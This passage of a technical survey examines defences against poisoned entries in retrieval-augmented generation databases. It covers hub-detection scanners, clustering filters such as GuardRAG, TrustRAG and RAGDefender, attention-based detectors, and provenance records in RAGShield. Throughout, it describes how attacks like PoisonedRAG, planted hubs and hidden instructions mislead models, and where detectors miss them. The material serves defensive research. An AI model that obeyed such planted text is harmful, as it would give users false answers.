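In February 2026 Cisco released an open-source scanner for planted hubs, described in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026). The scanner first assembles a set of sample queries from the embeddings of randomly chosen entries and the centres of clusters of entries. The cluster centres ensure that small subjects are represented. The operator can also add real user queries. In the main tests, the scanner used 10,000 sample queries, half from random entries and half from cluster centres, and fetched 20 results for each.

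It then counts how often each entry appears, giving more weight to appearances where the entry ranks near the top or is very close to the query, because an entry that often ranks first influences more answers than one that often ranks twentieth. The entry's hub rate $h$ is this weighted total divided by the number of queries.

The scanner next works out how unusual that rate is. The ordinary method would compare it with the mean and standard deviation, but hubs inflate both. The scanner uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of all the rates from their own median:

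$$z=\frac{h-\mathrm{median}}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the rates follow a bell curve. Suppose a small database has a median rate of 0.03 and a MAD of 0.01, and a suspect entry has a rate of 0.30. Then

$$z=\frac{0.30-0.03}{1.4826\times0.01}\approx18$$

Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats. If 2% of the entries were hubs with the same rate of 0.30, the ordinary method would give each a score of only about 6.5, because the hubs would increase the standard deviation. The robust score would stay close to 18.

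The formula can fail in large databases. Ten thousand queries with 20 results each return at most 200,000 different entries, so in a database of a million entries, at least 800,000 never appear. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the formula divides by zero. A scanner needs either a minimum value for the denominator or a different baseline. Li and colleagues tested a simpler detector based on the same kind of count. They took the median over only the entries that appeared at least once, and removed any entry that appeared more than twice as often as that median.

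### Spread, stability and topic

A high hub rate doesn't show whether the queries had anything in common. A page on annual leave might appear often because the sample contains many questions about annual leave. The scanner therefore sorts the queries into $n$ clusters by meaning and measures how evenly an entry's appearances are spread among them, using normalised entropy:

$$E=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\log p_j$$

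Here $p_j$ is the share of the entry's appearances that come from cluster $j$. With four clusters, an entry that appears only for queries from one of them has a share of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so $E=0$. An entry with a quarter of its appearances in each cluster has $E=\log 4/\log 4=1$. With 16 clusters, an entry that appears equally often in just four has $E=\log 4/\log 16=0.5$. In Cisco's tests, general hubs scored 0.92 and topic hubs 0.06, so this measure helps detect general hubs but not topic hubs.

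For the 200 most suspicious entries, the stability check adds a little random noise to the queries, runs them again, and divides each entry's new number of appearances by its old one. A ratio near 1 suggests that the entry sits near the centre of the space, where small changes to the query make little difference.

The evidence for this check is less convincing. Adding noise to queries changed how often hubs appeared by less than 4% for those made by gradual optimisation, like those of Zhang and colleagues, and by up to 68% for cruder hubs made by averaging document embeddings. But the test used 15 times the default noise setting. In 512 dimensions, the default turns a query by about 13 degrees and the test setting by about 74, which leaves little of the original question. The scanner also treats high stability as suspicious, whereas the cruder hubs stood out because they were unstable.

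To find topic hubs, the scanner calculates hub rates separately for each topic, using metadata labels or clusters of queries. Suppose a sample of 10,000 queries includes 200 about pensions, and an entry appears for 80 of those and no others. Its hub rate is only 0.8% overall but 40% for pensions. In mixed-media databases, the scanner similarly checks for entries that appear unusually often for queries of another media type, such as images that match too many text queries.

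The scanner combines the results in a weighted sum. The robust z-score has a weight of 1.0, the topic and mixed-media scores 0.5 each, spread 0.3 and stability 0.2. Scaling each score to between 0 and 1 beforehand is optional. Without scaling, an entry with a z-score of 18.2, a spread of 0.9 and a stability of 1 gets 18.2 + 0.27 + 0.2 ≈ 18.7, nearly all of it from the z-score. Five scaled scores could add up to at most 2.5, but the planted hubs in Cisco's tests scored 13 to 17, so those totals must include unscaled scores.

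### How many planted hubs it found

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three databases of about 5,000 items: Food-101 (photographs of dishes), MS-COCO (captioned photographs) and FiQA (financial texts). They measured the results against an alert budget, the share of the database that an operator is willing to review, starting with the highest-scoring entries.

| Database | Hubs planted | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Hubs found | Alerts that were hubs |
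|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Food-101 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| MS-COCO | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| MS-COCO | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| FiQA | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 100% | 100% |

These are strong results for hubs made without regard to the detector. But the test allowed ten alerts for ten hubs, and a real operator, who doesn't know how many hubs there are, could match the two numbers only by luck. Habler and colleagues also optimised the hub embeddings directly, so even the FiQA test didn't require anyone to write a text that produces such an embedding. Pathak and Sharma did test hubs made from actual words, using their own detector, which also counts appearances. It caught only 91% of these hubs on average, and 79% in the worst of five runs, though it caught every hub whose embedding they optimised directly to attract queries in general.

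Two of Cisco's measures, the z-score and the spread measure, accounted for most of the detection. On Food-101, the z-score alone found eight of the ten hubs within the 0.2% budget, and adding the spread measure raised that to all ten. The full set of measures found nine, but with so few hubs a difference of one means little.

The scanner did much worse when the database also contained benign hubs. Habler and colleagues planted ten topic hubs alongside 15 benign general hubs and allowed ten alerts, all of which went to benign hubs. When they restricted the queries to the target topic, the scan found all ten topic hubs. The unrestricted scan had still given the topic hubs high scores, since each outscored a randomly chosen benign item 99.5% of the time on average. In a database of 5,000, that would put about 25 benign items above a typical topic hub, so a few dozen alerts might have been enough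 to find most of the topic hubs.

Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from separate thresholds for each topic in a database of 100,000 documents. They attribute this to question embeddings pointing in broadly similar directions even across topics, so an entry that dominates one topic usually appears for others as well. The two findings can be reconciled because Pathak and Sharma flagged every entry above a fixed threshold, so benign hubs couldn't use up the alerts. They found an exception in a compact collection of COVID-19 research with only 50 queries, where a topic hub escaped both the overall and the topic threshold.

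### Clean databases and natural hubs

By default, Cisco's scanner labels an entry high-risk if its score is at or above the 99th percentile and medium-risk if its score is between the 98th and 99th. Percentiles only rank entries against one another, so even in a clean database of a million entries, the scanner will label about 10,000 high-risk and another 10,000 medium-risk.

Habler and colleagues ran the scanner on a million MS MARCO passages without planting anything. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and the 2,000 highest-scoring passages all scored below 10. They suggest investigating entries that score above 10, which would have produced no alerts here. A fixed limit is much more sensible than a percentile, but the planted hubs that scored 13 to 17 were in the three small databases, and nobody tested what a planted hub would score among the million passages.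 Hub rates depend on the size of the database and the number of queries, so an operator should plant a few harmless test hubs in a copy of the database before adopting 10 as the limit.

An entry with a high score isn't necessarily malicious. A company's contact list may be a correct result for questions about payroll, parking and lost passes. *NeighborRetr* (2025), which deals with searches across images and text, distinguishes good hubs (entries that match many queries) from bad ones and tries to strengthen the good ones.

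General usefulness is a poor predictor of which entries are natural hubs. Pathak and Sharma scored each document by the share of 5,571 sample queries for which it would enter the top ten. They set the threshold at about four queries, so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. Definitions and overview pages exceeded it 1.1% of the time, no more often than random documents. But the threshold flagged 86% of the 1,000 documents that appeared most often for the queries, and 94% in a second database of general web and encyclopaedia text. Those documents were genuine, and the count alone couldn't distinguish them from planted ones.

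Somebody therefore has to check a flagged entry's content or source. In Cisco's announcement of the scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content. That should work for a hub with hidden instructions, but a plausible false statement is much harder to detect this way.

### The choice of sample queries

How well a count of appearances works depends on the sample queries. Li and colleagues drew theirs from the stored entries, much as Cisco's scanner does when it has no real queries. Their detector worked well when the planted embeddings were at the centres of clusters of entries. In HotpotQA, it cut planted entries' share of the top-ten results from 77.0% to 7.1%.

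Questions are usually worded differently from documents, so their embeddings lie in a somewhat different region. To place poison there, Li and colleagues then collected questions from public datasets, embedded them with the same model as the target database and planted entries at the centres of the clusters they formed. The planted entries now held 93.4% of the places in the search results for HotpotQA's real queries. The detector reduced that only to 91.9%, because its sample queries were taken from documents and rarely came near the poison. Cisco's artificial samples also come from the stored entries, so operators have good reason to add real queries from their logs.

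Better sampling doesn't help against poison aimed at one question. Suppose an attacker plants PoisonedRAG's five texts about who runs OpenAI. A sample of 10,000 queries may not include that question. If it does, each of the five texts gains one appearance, just as a genuine article on the subject would. Habler and colleagues list attacks that produce few appearances among the scanner's limitations, and Pathak and Sharma exclude attacks on single questions from their study. The unapproved refund policy in Eric's test would also pass, because it appears for questions about refunds, as a refund policy should, and its only error is the number of days.

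## The case for checking only what a query retrieves

When a user asks a question, the system searches the database as usual, and a check inspects the few texts retrieved before the language model reads them. This check doesn't depend on sample queries, so it can also cover poisoned entries aimed at a single question.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardRAG* that operators can't realistically verify every document in a large database that keeps changing. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) add that cleaning a database before indexing it can't catch poison that arrives later. An entry added an hour after an audit may reach a prompt well before the next audit. GuardRAG's argument is weaker for similarity audits than for fact-checking, since CleanBase checked 5.4 million passages. But poison does no harm until a search retrieves it, so most of the work in an audit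 goes into entries that nobody is asking about.

There are also numerical reasons to check at query time. In PoisonedRAG's test on Natural Questions, about one entry in 5,400 was poisoned, but five of the top ten results for a targeted question can be poisoned. False positives also do less harm. At the 4% rate that CleanBase had on HotpotQA, a query-time check on five genuine results would remove about one text in every five queries, and each removal would affect only that answer because the entry stays in the database. Software can also compare all 45 pairs among ten results, whereas the entries in Natural Questions form about 3.6 trillion pairs.

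The drawback of checking only what a query retrieves is that poisoned entries stay in the database. The check has to catch them every time a query retrieves them, while the user waits.

### How GuardRAG works

GuardRAG, from October 2026, looks for a group of retrieved texts that are suspiciously close together and removes it. It needs no training or extra calls to a language model.

The defense first fetches twice as many texts as the system normally uses, ten instead of five in the tests. When two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. The extra texts matter because removing poison from a small set can leave the model with little to answer from. Jiao and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with three poisoned texts per question and Llama-2-13B as the model. Filtering five results cut attack success from 76% to 8%, but only 60% of the answers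 were correct. With ten results, filtering cut attack success to 3% and raised accuracy to 86%. Fetching ten results without filtering them left attack success at 74%.

The next step sorts the remaining texts into groups. GuardRAG scales all embeddings to length 1 and measures the straight-line distance between them, which equals $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$, where cos is their cosine similarity. Identical directions give a distance of 0, and a cosine similarity of 0.98 gives 0.2. GuardRAG finds each text's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances from smallest to largest as $\delta_{(1)},\delta_{(2)},\dots$, and looks for the largest gap between consecutive values. If that gap comes after position $j^*$, the threshold is its midpoint:

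$$\tau=\frac{\delta_{(j^*)}+\delta_{(j^*+1)}}{2}$$

Suppose a search about refund deadlines leaves five texts, A to E, with nearest-neighbour distances of 0.21, 0.21, 0.22, 0.55 and 0.60. The smallest distance always appears twice because the two closest texts are each other's nearest neighbours. The largest gap is between 0.22 and 0.55, so the threshold is their midpoint, 0.385.

GuardRAG then treats each text as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the average distance between a text in one and a text in the other, taken over all such pairs. Merging stops when the closest groups are further apart than the threshold. A, B and C end up in one group, while D and E each stay alone.

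Every list of different distances has a largest gap, even when there is no poison, so the threshold can be high enough to put unrelated texts in one group. GuardRAG therefore sets an upper limit of 0.702 on the threshold, which is 80% of the average distance between genuine results in a sample of 300 queries. If the threshold exceeds that limit, GuardRAG resets it to zero, forms no groups and removes nothing.

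Finally, GuardRAG gives each group of at least three texts a suspicion score and removes the group with the highest:

$$S=\cos(q,\mu)\times\log(n+1)\times\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $q$ is the question's embedding, $\mu$ is the centre of the group, $n$ is the number of texts in it, $\sigma$ is their spread (their average distance from the centre) and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The three factors measure relevance, size and compactness. If A, B and C have a relevance of 0.9 and a spread of 0.13, they score 0.9 × 1.39 / 0.13 ≈ 9.6. A looser group of four with a relevance of 0.8 and a spread of 0.35 would score about 3.7. Compactness has the most influence, since halving the spread doubles the score, while doubling the group from three texts to six raises it by about 40%.

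Genuine texts that agree on the right answer can also be relevant and close together. GuardRAG doesn't check whether a group's claim is true, so it depends on planted texts being more alike than genuine ones.

### What GuardRAG caught

Jiao and colleagues examined 900 cases, covering three attacks on three databases with 100 questions each. In 896 of them, the poisoned texts were closer to one another on average than to the benign texts. The four exceptions all came from the white-box version of PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, a collection of web pages. GuardRAG's clustering put all the retrieved poisoned texts in a single group in 862 of the 900 cases.

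The table shows results with five poisoned texts per question, averaged over six language models. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate with GuardRAG running, and the bracketed figure is the share of retrieved benign texts that GuardRAG wrongly removed. POISONCRAFT builds its poisoned texts from a fixed template and adds a tuned string of characters.

| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
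|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 4.0% (3%) | 0.8% (6%) | 8.0% (10%) |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 6.0% (1%) | 5.7% (2%) | 16.2% (8%) |
| POISONCRAFT | 2.2% (0%) | 4.5% (0%) | 2.7% (1%) |

Without a defence, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 77% to 87% of questions with Llama-2-13B and on 23% to 40% with GPT-4o, so GuardRAG greatly reduced the success rate, especially for Llama-2-13B, the weaker model. As with CleanBase, some of the remaining successes weren't caused by poison. On HotpotQA, GuardRAG removed every poisoned text from the black-box attack, yet 8% of GPT-4o's answers still contained the attacker's phrase. These attacks weren't designed to evade GuardRAG, and success rates were higher when attackers tried to evade it.

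Adapting the threshold to each question helped. On MS MARCO, a fixed threshold of 0.4 caught only 18% of the black-box texts. A fixed threshold of 0.6 caught 83% but also removed 24% of the benign ones. The adaptive threshold caught 95% and removed 10%.

MS MARCO was the hardest of the three databases, probably because its planted PoisonedRAG texts were, on average, closer to the genuine texts than the genuine texts were to one another. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five planted texts gave Montgomery County, four genuine ones gave the correct answer, Lehigh County, and the tenth result was a page of apartment listings. The largest gap was between the apartment page and the other nine texts. This put the threshold at 0.697, just under the limit, so GuardRAG grouped those nine together and removed them all. The model still answered "Lehigh County" with only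 the apartment listings as context, presumably because it had learned the fact in training. It couldn't answer a question about a company's own refund policy that way.

### TrustRAG and RAGDefender

GuardRAG does not act on groups of one or two texts, so an attacker who plants only one or two can evade it. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) handles small numbers of planted texts by adding a second stage that relies on the language model's internal knowledge.

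TrustRAG's first stage uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to split the retrieved texts into two groups. K-means produces two groups even when there has been no attack, so always removing the tighter one would discard many genuine texts. In one test on Natural Questions without any poison, that rule kept only 51% of the clean texts. TrustRAG therefore also measures how much wording the texts in a group share, and it keeps the group if the overlap is low. This raised the share of clean texts kept to 88%.

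In the second stage, the language model writes a short passage answering the question from memory. It compares this with the retrieved texts and discards those that conflict with the most consistent information or look manipulative. It then answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. This takes two more model calls than ordinary RAG. The table gives attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model and five texts retrieved per question.

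| Poisoned texts planted per question | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering accounted for most of the reduction in the rate when there were several planted texts. With only one, the first stage is designed to keep nearly every text, and using the model's own knowledge lowered the rate from 50% to 9%.

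TrustRAG also did well in an independent benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where it held all 13 attacks to a success rate of 6% or less on Natural Questions. It cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 62% to 5%, while filters for unnatural wording and unusual embedding length left it at 60% and 61%. Accuracy under attack ranged from 67% to 82%, so many answers were still wrong or missing even when the attacker didn't get the intended answer.

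Much of this protection depends on the questions being about public facts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of the Natural Questions correctly without retrieving anything, so it often had a correct answer to compare with the planted one. It would have no such answer to a question about a private refund policy. If a fact has changed since training, such as who runs a company, the model's outdated answer may conflict with a correct text. Organisations often adopt RAG to handle private or changing information.

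RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) present in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, makes no extra model calls. It estimates how many of the retrieved texts are poisoned and removes that number. For questions that a single passage can answer, it splits the texts into two groups and finds the five words that best characterise the whole set. Its estimate is the size of the larger group if more than half of the texts contain at least three of those words, and the size of the smaller group otherwise. For questions that require several passages, it counts the texts whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the figures for the whole set.

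RAGDefender chooses which texts to remove by looking at the most similar pairs. If it estimates that $N$ texts are planted, it takes the $N(N-1)/2$ closest pairs, which is the number of pairs that $N$ texts can form. It scores each text by summing the squares of its similarities in those pairs, then removes the $N$ highest-scoring texts. For example, if the estimate is four, it takes six pairs. If four planted texts are closer to one another than to anything else, each appears in three of the six pairs and no genuine text appears in any.

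Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender on Natural Questions with 20 planted texts for every five genuine ones. Attack success with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each text separately and then combines the answers, reduced it only to 69%, because planted texts outnumbered genuine ones. On average, RAGDefender estimated that 21.4 texts were planted, and it caught 94% of the planted texts. RAGDefender needed both of its steps. With 30 planted texts, attack success averaged 34% with the first step alone, 52% with the second alone and 5% with both.

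A detector that looks for similarity can catch a flood of planted texts fairly easily, even though such a flood is a severe test for the language model. On MS MARCO, the planted texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 with each other, compared with 0.309 for benign texts. RAGDefender's results also varied with the rest of the system. In BlendedRAG, which combines several kinds of search, it lowered attack success on MS MARCO only from 87% to 78%. Kim and colleagues also report that performance can be inconsistent when a system retrieves more than ten texts.

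| | GuardRAG | TrustRAG | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it removes | At most one group of three or more texts | A group of close texts with shared wording, then texts that the model rejects | As many texts as it estimates are poisoned |
| A single planted text | Normally passes | Mostly left to the second stage | Passes unless it closely resembles another text |
| Extra language-model calls | None | Two | None |

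For single-passage questions, RAGDefender always estimates that at least one retrieved text is poisoned, because both of its groups contain at least one text. It therefore removes something even when every result is genuine, whereas GuardRAG removes no group unless it finds one with three texts.

An attacker can also alter a genuine text without adding any copies. Giri and colleagues built a query-time check that flags suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions and texts that don't fit with the other results. It also compares the model's answer with the retrieved texts. In tests with about 15 poisoned documents of each kind, it caught every document with an added instruction but none in which the attacker had only swapped a name or a number.

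### Signs of poison inside the model

Another approach, which doesn't require several similar texts, is to watch how the language model behaves when it reads poisoned text. In *When Context Bites* (August 2026), Ren, Luo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave higher probabilities to the words of poisoned answers than to those of clean ones, and that the poisoned answers varied less across ten repeats of the same question. A check that looks for uncertainty, on the reasoning that a planted text may contradict genuine ones, would therefore tend to rate the poisoned answers as more reliable.

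Some detectors need access to the model's internals. Operators have this access if they run an open-weight model themselves, but usually not if they use a commercial model through an online service. GuardRAG, TrustRAG and RAGDefender work in both cases.

An early example is *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024), which detects poisoned answers from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. The researchers recorded every layer's activations for the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of a word), then trained a neural network to place the activations of correct answers near one another and far from those of poisoned answers. RevPRAG gives a new answer the label of the closest example in a small labelled set, usually of 100.

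RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers from five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. It wrongly flagged about 1% of correct answers in most tests and 7% in the worst. When only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, it still caught 97% to 99%. But the training examples were either correct answers or successful attacks. The setup left out ordinary mistakes and failed attacks, which a detector would also encounter in real use. RevPRAG also labels the answer as a whole, so an operator who gets an alarm still has to find the entry responsible.

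Ren and colleagues used attention instead, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the attention that each retrieved document receives while the model writes its answer, and divides by the document's length so that long documents don't dominate. It converts the results into shares $w_k$ that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy:

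$$H=-\sum_k w_k\log w_k$$

High entropy means attention is spread out. If five documents each have a share of 0.2, $H$ is about 1.61. If one has 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, $H$ falls to about 0.78. Poisoned texts tended to attract most of the attention and so lower the entropy. D-SCAN feeds the entropy and similar measurements, including some for individual tokens, into a simple linear classifier. The shares can also indicate which document attracted the most attention.

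The tests used questions that require facts from several documents, with two of the five retrieved texts replaced by PoisonedRAG texts. The scores below are the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen poisoned case above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For comparison, Ren and colleagues also tested ordinary language models as detectors, without special training.

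| Detector | Needs internals? | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | Yes | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one answer | Yes | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| RevPRAG | Yes | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B used directly | No | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B used directly | No | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

RevPRAG did far worse in these tests than in its own paper, perhaps because they included attacks that failed to change the answer. D-SCAN still detected many of these failed attacks, so an operator can learn of an attack before one succeeds. When the system generated only one answer, though, D-SCAN was barely better than Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model that needs no access to the answering model's internals. The larger Qwen3-30B did little better than guessing, so an operator would have to test a model before relying on it as a detector.

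The choice of questions probably helped D-SCAN. When an answer requires several documents, a model should normally spread its attention among them, so a concentration on one or two stands out. But if a customer asks how many days they have to request a refund, one policy contains the whole answer, and a model that concentrates on it may be working correctly.

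## The case for provenance: who inserted an entry and when

Most of the similarity checks would have missed the unapproved 180-day refund policy in Eric's test, and a language model couldn't have rejected it based on its training data. But an operator with a record of each entry's origin could have discovered that nobody had approved it, without judging the text.

In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) argues for provenance records as an alternative to what he calls an arms race. Content checks flag unusual text or embeddings, so an attacker can keep rewriting a document, making it more fluent and harder to detect, until nothing about it is unusual. An attestation is a signed statement that ties a document's content to its source and time. Patil writes that "you either have a valid cryptographic attestation or you don't", so an attacker can't get closer to having one by improving the text.

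Provenance records are also useful where similarity checks are weakest. They apply to a single planted entry as well as to a group, and to private facts and specialist subjects. If one entry from an account turns out to be false, the operator can look up everything else that account inserted. This approach assumes that the people and programs with write permission are trustworthy, since a false document can carry a valid signature.

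### What a useful record holds

A provenance record lists an entry's source, who or what inserted it, when, and how it has changed. The record is much more useful if it also includes a hash of the content and the version of the embedding model. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing one digit of the text produces a completely different string. Hashes, signatures and metadata are standard tools for checking documents of any kind, and RAND's *Data Provenance* includes all three in its guidance on AI systems.

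Suppose a customer hears that refunds are available for 180 days, and the operator finds that the answer came from an entry with this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry | refunds-0047 |
| Source | Direct upload, file "refunds_new.docx" |
| Inserted by | Account temp-17, through the web upload form |
| Time | 3 August 2026, 21:40 UTC |
| Content hash | 7c1e…a940 |
| Embedding model | embed-v3, version 3.1 |
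| Later changes | 3 August 2026, 21:52 UTC: temp-17 changed the label from "draft" to "approved" |

The operator first hashes the stored text again. If the result is still 7c1e…a940, the text hasn't changed since the upload, so nobody has altered a genuine policy. The source field shows that the file didn't come from the company's policy library, and the list of changes shows that the uploader approved it twelve minutes after the upload. The operator can then search for everything else temp-17 inserted, which may reveal poisoned entries that no user has complained about.

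An operator who knows the model version can also embed the text again and compare the result with the stored embedding. The two should be almost identical unless somebody supplied an embedding unrelated to its text, as Li and colleagues did.

The 180-day figure could still be correct, since a temporary worker might have uploaded a genuine new policy before the library was updated. Somebody has to ask the policy's owner whether it is genuine, but that is much easier to settle than whether a fluent paragraph looks suspicious.

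The "inserted by" field needs to record the channel as well as the account. For the promotional memories that Microsoft found, recording that the request came from a prewritten prompt in an outside link would let an investigator trace the entry to the advertiser, not just to the user who clicked.

### What vector databases log

Most vector databases can produce an audit log, which lists requests with the time and some details of each. The table compares four products using Qdrant's *Security & Access Control*, Pinecone's *Configure audit logs*, Weaviate's *Logging* and Zilliz's *VectorDB Audit Logs*. Zilliz Cloud is a managed version of the open-source database Milvus.

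| Product | Is the audit log on by default? | What it contains about a new entry |
|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | No if self-hosted; yes in Qdrant Cloud | Time, type of request, collection and client address if available; the user only in some cases |
| Pinecone | No; requires an Enterprise plan or a compliance add-on for health data | Nothing |
| Weaviate | Yes, once the operator turns on role-based access control | Time, user, action, the resource and usually the client address |
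| Zilliz Cloud | No; requires an Enterprise plan or higher | Time, user or API key, action, database and details that vary by operation |

Pinecone's log is the least useful for finding poisoned entries. Pinecone's *Security overview* lists logged events such as creating an index, adding a user and deleting an API key, but not inserting or changing an entry. An attacker with a working key could therefore insert many entries without the log recording them. Zilliz Cloud does log such changes, and Zilliz's *VectorDB 監査ログリファレンス*, an older reference page in Japanese, includes inserting, updating and deleting entries among the logged actions.

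Other products also need some setup. IBM's instructions for monitoring open-source Milvus include switching on its access log. AWS announced logs of index changes and searches in *Amazon OpenSearch Serverless now adds audit logs for data plane APIs* (November 2025). Customers configure these logs through a separate service, CloudTrail. Elasticsearch's audit logs come only with certain subscriptions, according to Elastic's *Auditing security settings*. Chroma exports only traces, which show how requests move through the system, according to Chroma's *Backend Observability*.

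Even a complete log of requests falls short of a provenance record. If a program adds 400 entries to a Qdrant collection in one request, the log gains one line with the time, the collection and the method, "upsert_points". The documented fields include no entry numbers, content hashes, source files or model versions, so an operator who later finds a false entry can't tell from the log alone which request created it.

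The log may not identify the writer either. Qdrant records a user's name only when the request carries a signed access token. If five programs share one API key, their writes can be told apart only by network address. By default, Qdrant also keeps only the latest seven daily log files. If a false memory resurfaced weeks after someone planted it, as Kasabji described, the log of its insertion would already be gone.

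The program that inserts documents therefore has to create most of the record. It can list the source file, the person or agent that supplied the file, the embedding model, and a hash that it calculates before sending anything to the database. It can store these details in the entry's metadata, but it should also keep a copy elsewhere, because anyone with sufficient write access can overwrite metadata. With Qdrant, the program can attach its own tracing ID to each request, and Qdrant copies that ID into the audit log. If the program puts the same ID in the metadata of all 400 entries, an operator can trace any of them to the right line in the log.

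Operators have reasons beyond poisoning to turn these logs on. Cisco's 2024 white paper *Securing Vector Databases* recommends audit logging and minimal access rights against insiders who misuse legitimate accounts. A log can help identify such an insider afterwards, but it doesn't stop a false entry from reaching a prompt. To prevent that, the system has to check an entry's origin before storing or retrieving it.

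### Borrowing from software supply chains

Software companies faced a similar problem in the SolarWinds attack, which became public in 2020. Intruders added malicious code to the company's software build, and customers installed it as part of an ordinary update. Customers couldn't realistically read every line of the update, so they needed evidence of how the company had produced it and whether anyone had changed it on the way.

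Patil treats a RAG database like a software supply chain. Documents correspond to software packages, their publishers to the companies that build the software, and the pipeline that splits, embeds and retrieves text to the system that delivers it. For RAGShield, a system for government services published in March 2026, he borrows from two standards. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines three increasingly strict levels of evidence about how software was built. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed list of facts about origin to digital content.

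A bill of materials is a related record that lists the components in a product. Cisco recommends keeping one for AI systems, and RAND lists a version for machine learning called CycloneDX. This record can help an operator find every database that uses a faulty embedding model, but it usually isn't detailed enough to identify who inserted a particular entry.

The comparison with software has a practical gap, because RAGShield requires publishers to sign their documents and Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system. The US Government Publishing Office does already sign the Federal Register, though, which is the government's daily journal of rules and notices. For unsigned documents, he proposes accepting weaker evidence, such as a secure connection to the right website or agreement among several official sources, with each type able to earn less trust than a signature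 can. He designed these weaker levels but didn't implement them.

### How RAGShield uses a document's origin

RAGShield begins by removing text that a human reader can't see, such as characters of zero width and hidden layers in a PDF. It measures how much of the document this removed:

$$\delta=1-\frac{\text{length after cleaning}}{\text{length before cleaning}}$$

RAGShield blocks a document if δ, the fraction of its characters that are hidden, is above 0.20 and flags it if δ is above 0.05. A CV with 2,000 visible characters and 600 hidden ones has a δ of 600/2,600 ≈ 0.23, so RAGShield blocks it. If the CV instead hides a single sentence of 100 characters, δ is 100/2,100 ≈ 0.048, which is below both limits. The database must therefore store the cleaned text, or a short hidden instruction could still get through.

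The next step is to hash the cleaned text and check its attestation, in which the publisher has signed the hash, the source's name and the time with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Changing the text changes the hash, so the old signature no longer matches. RAGShield rejects documents without a valid signature.

It also gives each source a trust score. US law and the Federal Register get 1.0, agency publications 0.8, reports from bodies such as the Government Accountability Office 0.6, public comments 0.3, and unsigned or older material 0.1. The score isn't one of the signed fields, so it is safer to look it up by the source's name and ignore any score supplied with the document.

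When a user asks a question, RAGShield multiplies each entry's similarity by a power of its trust score:

$$\text{score}=\text{similarity}\times\tau^{\alpha}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trust score and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to trust. Patil used $\alpha=1$, which gives a public comment with a similarity of 0.80 a score of 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24. An agency publication with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48, so it ranks higher. With $\alpha=0$, trust has no effect and the comment ranks first. The order changes at an $\alpha$ of about 0.29, so even a mild preference for trusted sources can outweigh a large difference in similarity. This lowers the rank of true comments as well as false ones, so the system can lose some useful answers.

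RAGShield also sets a minimum trust score for texts used to answer questions on sensitive subjects. The minimum is 0.8 for legal or medical questions, 0.6 for financial questions and 0.3 for questions about procedures.

RAGShield uses taint labels to keep a document's trust score from being lost when software splits the document into chunks and mixes them with others. A taint label marks how far the system should distrust a piece of text. Each chunk takes the label of its document, and each embedding takes the label of its chunk. A prompt takes the worst label among its chunks, and the answer takes the worse of the prompt's label and the question's. If three chunks come from an agency and one from a public comment, the whole answer carries the public comment's label. This rule is cautious, since it applies even if the model ignored the comment. RAGShield can then show the answer with a warning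 or refuse to give it.

Patil also proves a limit on what attackers can achieve if they can't produce valid signatures. If a share $p$ of the documents has valid attestations, he concludes that

$$\text{attack success}\le(1-p)\times\text{attack success without the defence}$$

With 90% of documents signed and an undefended success rate of 90%, the limit on attack success would be 9%. That is too optimistic, because it assumes that an attack weakens in proportion to the share of unsigned documents. PoisonedRAG needs only five texts per question, so attackers who can insert that many unsigned texts may succeed as often as they would without the defense. The result is convincing when every document must be signed ($p=1$), because the system would reject those texts.

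### Five kinds of attacker

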